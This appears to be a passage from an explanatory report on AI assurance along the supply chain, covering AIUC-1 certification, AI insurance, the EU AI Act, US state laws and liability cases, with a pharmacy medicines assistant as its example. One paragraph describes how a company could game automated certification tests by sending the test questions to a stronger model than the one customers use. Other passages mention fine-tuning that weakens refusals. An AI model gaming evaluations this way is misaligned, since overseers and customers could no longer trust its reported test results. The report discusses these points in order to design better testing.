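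For a buyer worried about safeguards that weaken after fine-tuning, AIUC-1 offers much more than ISO/IEC 42001. A firm can choose its auditor but can't look for an easier technical test, because AIUC runs all of them. The firm also decides which of its agents to certify and which tools and uses to include, so a pharmacy should check that the certified agent is the one on its website. It should also ask how the agent performed on questions about medicines, because an attack that tries to extract private data doesn't test whether the agent gives the right dose of paracetamol.

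AIUC's independence is harder to judge. The company writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests and arranges insurance for agents that pass. No outside body accredits it. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with one of AIUC's founders and an auditor, argues that AIUC has a good reason to test honestly if it has to pay for the damage caused by a dangerous agent it approved. But the insurance goes through Lloyd's of London, so other insurers may carry much of the loss, while AIUC gains from every new client.

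The scheme may still spread quickly. The American accountants' institute AICPA, whose criteria accountants use for SOC 2 reports, launched a joint certification with AIUC in October 2026, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accounting firms can therefore offer AI tests to software companies that already pay them for a security report, much as ISO 9000 auditors later sold ISO 14001 audits to the same factories.

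### What insurers could reward

An insurer can turn a good test result into money. Suppose the software company has a 2% chance each year of a $500,000 claim over a wrong dose. The insurer's expected cost is:

0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000

If regular testing halves the chance, the expected cost falls to $5,000. If the insurer passed on the whole saving, the company would be $2,000 a year better off after paying $3,000 for the testing programme. These figures are invented, but they show how testing could pay for itself even if no pharmacy asked for it. An insurer could also refuse to cover an untested assistant, or require a new test after each change of model.

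*AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) says that an insurer who puts a price on AI failures will discipline companies faster than any governance framework. AIUC had just raised $40 million based on that idea. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's also introduced a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses from malfunctioning AI tools. It can pay out when a tool's performance drops well below its initial level, so someone has to measure that level first.

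Other insurers have moved to keep AI losses out of their ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover, using standard wording from the data company Verisk. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies. In August 2026, Insurance Journal reported that cyber insurers were adapting their policies to AI agents. The following month it carried the notice *Risk & Insurance Education Alliance Opens Enrollment for Certified AI Insurance Credential* (2026), which suggests that the industry still has to train people for this work.

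An exclusion could lead a firm to test its model. If the pharmacy's general policy no longer covers its AI assistant, the pharmacy has to buy separate cover, and the insurer providing it may ask for test results. But a chain of nine shops may not notice a new exclusion at renewal, and would carry the whole risk without knowing it.

Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate how much a given test reduces losses. They may also face many claims at once. A fire in one pharmacy doesn't make a fire at a pharmacy in another town more likely, but if three hundred insured assistants run on the same model, one bad update could make all of them worse on the same day. Insurers may respond by setting low limits on what they pay, which would leave the largest harms uncovered.

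Insurers also care only about harm that leads to a claim, and a job applicant who was unfairly rejected will seldom make one. The severe harms that labs test for, such as help with biological weapons, could cost far more than any policy would pay.

### A certificate for a product that keeps changing

A certificate would have to name the exact system tested, as the pharmacy group's contract clause does, for the pharmacy to learn anything from it about the kind of safety testing labs do. It should also give the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary questions that got a dangerous answer, because "passed" means little without these figures. If the software company fine-tuned the model, the certificate should include the model's refusal rates before and after.

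For dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons, the software company could cite the lab's evaluation of the same model version, as long as the company's own changes didn't make the model more capable. AIUC-1 seems to allow something like this, since a firm can either build safeguards against catastrophic misuse or document existing ones.

The harder problem is time, because an AI assistant may have a new model by the time its certificate arrives. Suppose a change makes the assistant worse at some random point between two tests. On average it will go unnoticed for half the interval, which is six months with annual tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. If customers ask 10,000 questions a month, that means:

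- annual tests: 6 × 10,000 = 60,000 questions
- quarterly tests: 1.5 × 10,000 = 15,000 questions

Quarterly tests are a large improvement, but 15,000 questions is still a lot. A better certificate would lapse whenever the model, instructions or filters change, and renew automatically once the new version passes the same tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends automating audit procedures where possible so that auditors can monitor systems as they change.

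The software company could cheat on automatic tests, for example by sending the test questions to a better model than the one its customers use. The remedy from Gujarat would work here too. A tester the company didn't choose could submit a random sample of questions through the live website, as an ordinary customer would, and compare the answers with the official results.

CertSearch already lets a buyer check whether an accredited management certificate is valid. A similar public record for AI products could list the version now in use, the date of its last test and the result. The nine-shop pharmacy chain could check that record before renewing its subscription, without hiring anyone.

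## What the law requires along the chain

A law can give duties to every firm in the chain, whereas contract clauses and certificates only help when a client asks for them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes furthest in dividing duties between the companies that make models, the firms that build on them and the firms that use the results. However, most of its rules for builders and users cover only uses that the law classes as high-risk, and these rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

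Under the Act, a firm is a "provider" if it develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. In the pharmacy case, the lab is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the pharmacy is a deployer.

### What a lab must tell the firms that build on its model

A model provider has to prepare two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The first describes how the provider trained and tested the model and gives its evaluation results. The provider gives this set to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, on request. The second goes to firms that plan to build the model into their own systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own legal duties.

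The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of this second set: the model's intended tasks, the usage policy, the release date, the size and architecture, the licence, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. It doesn't list test results, so the software company's right to learn how often attacks on the model succeed is less clear than its right to learn how many parameters the model has. The company could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without the attack figure. The lab could reply that the figure is a trade secret, and that the article protects trade secrets.

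Providers of free, open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The pharmacy receives neither set of documents, because it buys a finished product and doesn't integrate the model itself.

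### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

A firm that changes a model enough becomes a provider of the changed model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

Suppose the software company downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common approximation puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens:

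original training: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

threshold: one third of that = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The company fine-tunes the model on its 2,000 pharmacists' answers. If each has 500 tokens and the company runs through them three times, that makes 3 million tokens:

fine-tuning: 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

The fine-tuning would have to be about 1.7 million times larger to reach the threshold. If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold would instead be a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. Its fine-tuning would still be more than 18,000 times too small to reach the lower of these.

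The European Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the threshold, which it describes as forward-looking. A firm that crossed it would usually have to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm would take on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

This threshold measures computing power, but training on a small set of harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Under the guidelines, the threshold is only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards meets that test regardless of how much computing power it takes. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

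When a customer fine-tunes a model through a lab's API, it is unclear whether the lab or the customer has modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. That would suggest the lab has modified it, because the lab keeps the weights on its own servers.

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules for finished systems apply to high-risk ones. Some of these are used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. Others are part of regulated products, such as medical devices that an outside body must check before sale.

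The medicines assistant may or may not count as high-risk. If it only helps customers find the right leaflet, it probably doesn't. If it tells a particular customer which tablets she can combine, it may count as a medical device. Much depends on the purpose the software company states, so the company has a reason to describe its product modestly. The pharmacy chain's hiring software is much more clearly high-risk if it ranks applicants for jobs at the counter. The law may therefore require more care with the hiring software than with the assistant's advice about medicines.

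The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, document it, and test it before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses those thresholds, so the law doesn't supply the missing pass mark.

A small company that builds a hiring tool on a lab's model can't do all this without the lab's help. Article 25 therefore requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the lab will give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explicitly names AI models in this rule and makes breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the law-firm note *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations, so outsiders had little time to examine them.

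On paper this goes well beyond Annex XII, because it can give a small developer testing access it could never have negotiated. In practice, a lab with thousands of such customers will probably add a page to its standard terms and expect all of them to accept it. The Act also provides for free, voluntary model contract terms, according to the copy of the law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A small company could at least compare the lab's page with those.

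The rule fits open-weight models badly. It exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, even though a firm can download an open-weight model without its maker knowing. A licence could perhaps count as the written agreement, but the usual licences don't provide for help with testing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office was still drafting guidelines in June on responsibilities along the chain.

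A deployer can also become a provider under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose. If the pharmacy's manager starts ranking job applications with a general office chatbot, the pharmacy could take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider then has to hand over documents, explain known failures and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a cautious supplier will do because it takes only one sentence in the terms.

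### What deployers must do, and when

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people with real authority to oversee it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must inform workers before using the system on them, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

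This covers most of what a deployer could usefully do in monitoring and incident response, but it leaves out testing. If the pharmacy chain buys a hiring tool, Article 26 doesn't require it to check how the tool treats its own applicants, even though hospitals' experience suggests that a system can pass a general test and still fail where it is used.

Outside the high-risk category, deployers have few duties. The software company must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system. The July amendments also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so firms now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

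One new rule does extend the labs' safeguards down the chain, but only in a narrow area. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may offer a system in the EU that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amending law's preamble lists refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection as examples. The rule has no exemption for small firms, so even a small company that builds an image app on someone else's model must be able to show that its safeguards work. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material.

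| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties, including documents for downstream firms |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers, notice that a chatbot is an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, including Articles 25 and 26 |
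| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Both high-risk dates are later than the law first planned, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system on sale by its date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A maker of hiring software could therefore launch in November 2027 and put off compliance by avoiding significant design changes. That would be hard to keep up when models change every few months, unless regulators decide that a new model isn't a significant change.

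Enforcement is also divided between the AI Office, which supervises the lab's model, and national authorities, which supervise most systems built by other firms, as well as the deployers. A national authority investigating a wrong dose would have to ask the AI Office to obtain the lab's documents.

### American states and the White House accord

No American federal law divides duties in this way. Of the three state laws that come up most often in the debate, only Colorado's is written for deployers.

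| Law | Who has duties | Does it reach deployers? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI law | Developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions about people | Yes | A narrower 2026 version is due to take effect in January 2027 |

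SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so wrong doses at nine pharmacies would fall far below the threshold. The law also doesn't cover a firm that fine-tunes a frontier model, unless the firm itself uses enough computing power to meet the law's computing threshold. But anyone can read what labs publish under the law, so a small developer in Munich may learn more about severe risks from a report required by California than from the documents it can demand under Annex XII.

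The RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both states' laws make the lab responsible for safety and leave contracts and the courts to govern its customers.

Colorado's original 2024 law would have required deployers to assess the effects of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect. The new version drops the assessments and mainly requires deployers to give notice, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. Developers must give deployers documentation. The law would probably cover the pharmacy's hiring tool, but an assistant that answers questions about tablets doesn't make the kind of decision the law regulates.

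Some narrower laws regulate what a chatbot does in use. California's SB 243, for example, requires firms that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, whichever lab made the model. It excludes ordinary customer-service bots.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary and applies only to the companies that joined. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these reported commitments extends to the companies' customers. The standards could still affect customers indirectly if they required auditors to check how a lab vets the developers who use its API.

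The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. This liability would give labs a much stronger reason to ask what their customers are building.

### Regulate the developer, the lab or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with firms that make a model more dangerous by modifying it.

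A government could directly regulate the firms that deploy models. It could then act against a firm that removed a model's safeguards, without waiting for the lab to do so. Honest firms would know their legal duties, and even a simple registration requirement would let regulators identify the firms in the market. But there are thousands of them, and the costs would burden the smallest most. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. A firm that has only API access to a model may also be unable to find or repair the damage it has done.

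Regulating the labs would involve far fewer firms, and these have more money and expertise. Laws could require labs to check who their customers are, watch for dangerous fine-tuning, and leave a margin in their safety assessments for improvements that others may make to the models. Several labs say they already do some of this. But to protect themselves, labs might forbid useful modifications or store more private conversations. They can also do little about models that people have downloaded, and a lab could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company is legally barred from doing.

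The remaining option is to pass no new rules on modifications and rely on liability and voluntary guidance. Liability applies after harm occurs, so lawmakers don't have to list the dangers in advance. A government can try out guidance before making it compulsory, and courts may use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. But busy small firms may never read the guidance, injured people will struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, and case law develops slowly.

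Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now and, where governments regulate labs, a duty on the labs to consider how others might modify their models. They also recommend that governments watch for harm from modified models and, if harm appears, regulate a small group of downstream developers. That group would include firms that knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, and firms with other reasons to believe they had created an unacceptable risk. These firms would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

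This order of steps is sensible given how little proven harm there is so far. But the test for who must register has a weakness, because it depends on what a firm knows. The software company may have to register if it measures refusals after fine-tuning and finds that they have collapsed, but if it never measures them, it can truthfully say it didn't know. American lawyers once worried about ISO 14001 environmental audits for much the same reason. Requiring every firm that fine-tunes a regulated model to run a short standard test, which the lab could supply, would remove the advantage of not measuring refusals.

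The proposals also leave out firms that use a model unmodified, and they focus on risks serious enough to justify regulating the labs. They would do little about an ordinary assistant that gives a customer the wrong medication dose. A customer injured that way depends mostly on liability law.

### How liability could pay for testing

In theory, as long as the firms can bargain cheaply, which one the law holds liable hardly affects whether testing gets done. In the earlier insurance example, $3,000 of testing cuts the yearly chance of a $500,000 claim by one percentage point, which saves $5,000 a year on average. If the software company is liable, it will test to save its own money, and if the pharmacy is liable, it should be willing to pay the software company up to $5,000 to test.

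A liability cap changes the sums. Suppose the customer sues the pharmacy, which can recover only a year's fees of $3,600 from the software company. The yearly saving from testing is then:

software company: 0.01 × $3,600 = $36

pharmacy: 0.01 × $496,400 = $4,964

The software company won't spend $3,000 on tests that save it $36. The pharmacy still has good reason to pay for them. But it has to know about the risk, find the cap in its contract and be able to tell whether the software company really ran the tests, and a chain of nine shops may not be able to do any of these things.

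Contracts can also move the loss up or down the chain through an indemnity, a promise to cover another firm's losses. Williams and colleagues note that a contract between a lab and a developer could include one in either party's favour. If the software company indemnifies the lab, the lab has less reason to care how well the assistant works. But a fifteen-person company and its insurer can pay only so much, so a lab facing a multimillion-dollar claim would still want to know whether the company had tested its product.

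Few courts have ruled on who is liable when a company's chatbot misinforms a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The small-claims decision binds no other court, but it suggests that a business such as a pharmacy can't escape a claim by blaming the assistant on its website.

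American courts have issued some early rulings on firms further up the chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California held in 2024 that a maker of hiring software could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers who used it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed against both, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. Google was also much more closely tied to the company than a lab is to an ordinary API customer.

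European law is about to make such claims easier. Under a 2024 directive, the EU's rules on defective products will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove negligence, and can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These powers partly reduce the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a model.

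The directive also bars companies from limiting by contract what they owe the injured person. The $3,600 cap would still bind the pharmacy, but the customer could claim her full loss from the software company. She might also have a claim against the lab, if a court accepts that one wrong answer about ibuprofen can make a general-purpose model a defective component. Until a court rules on that question, a lab selling to European developers has some reason to ask for their test results before a health product goes on sale.
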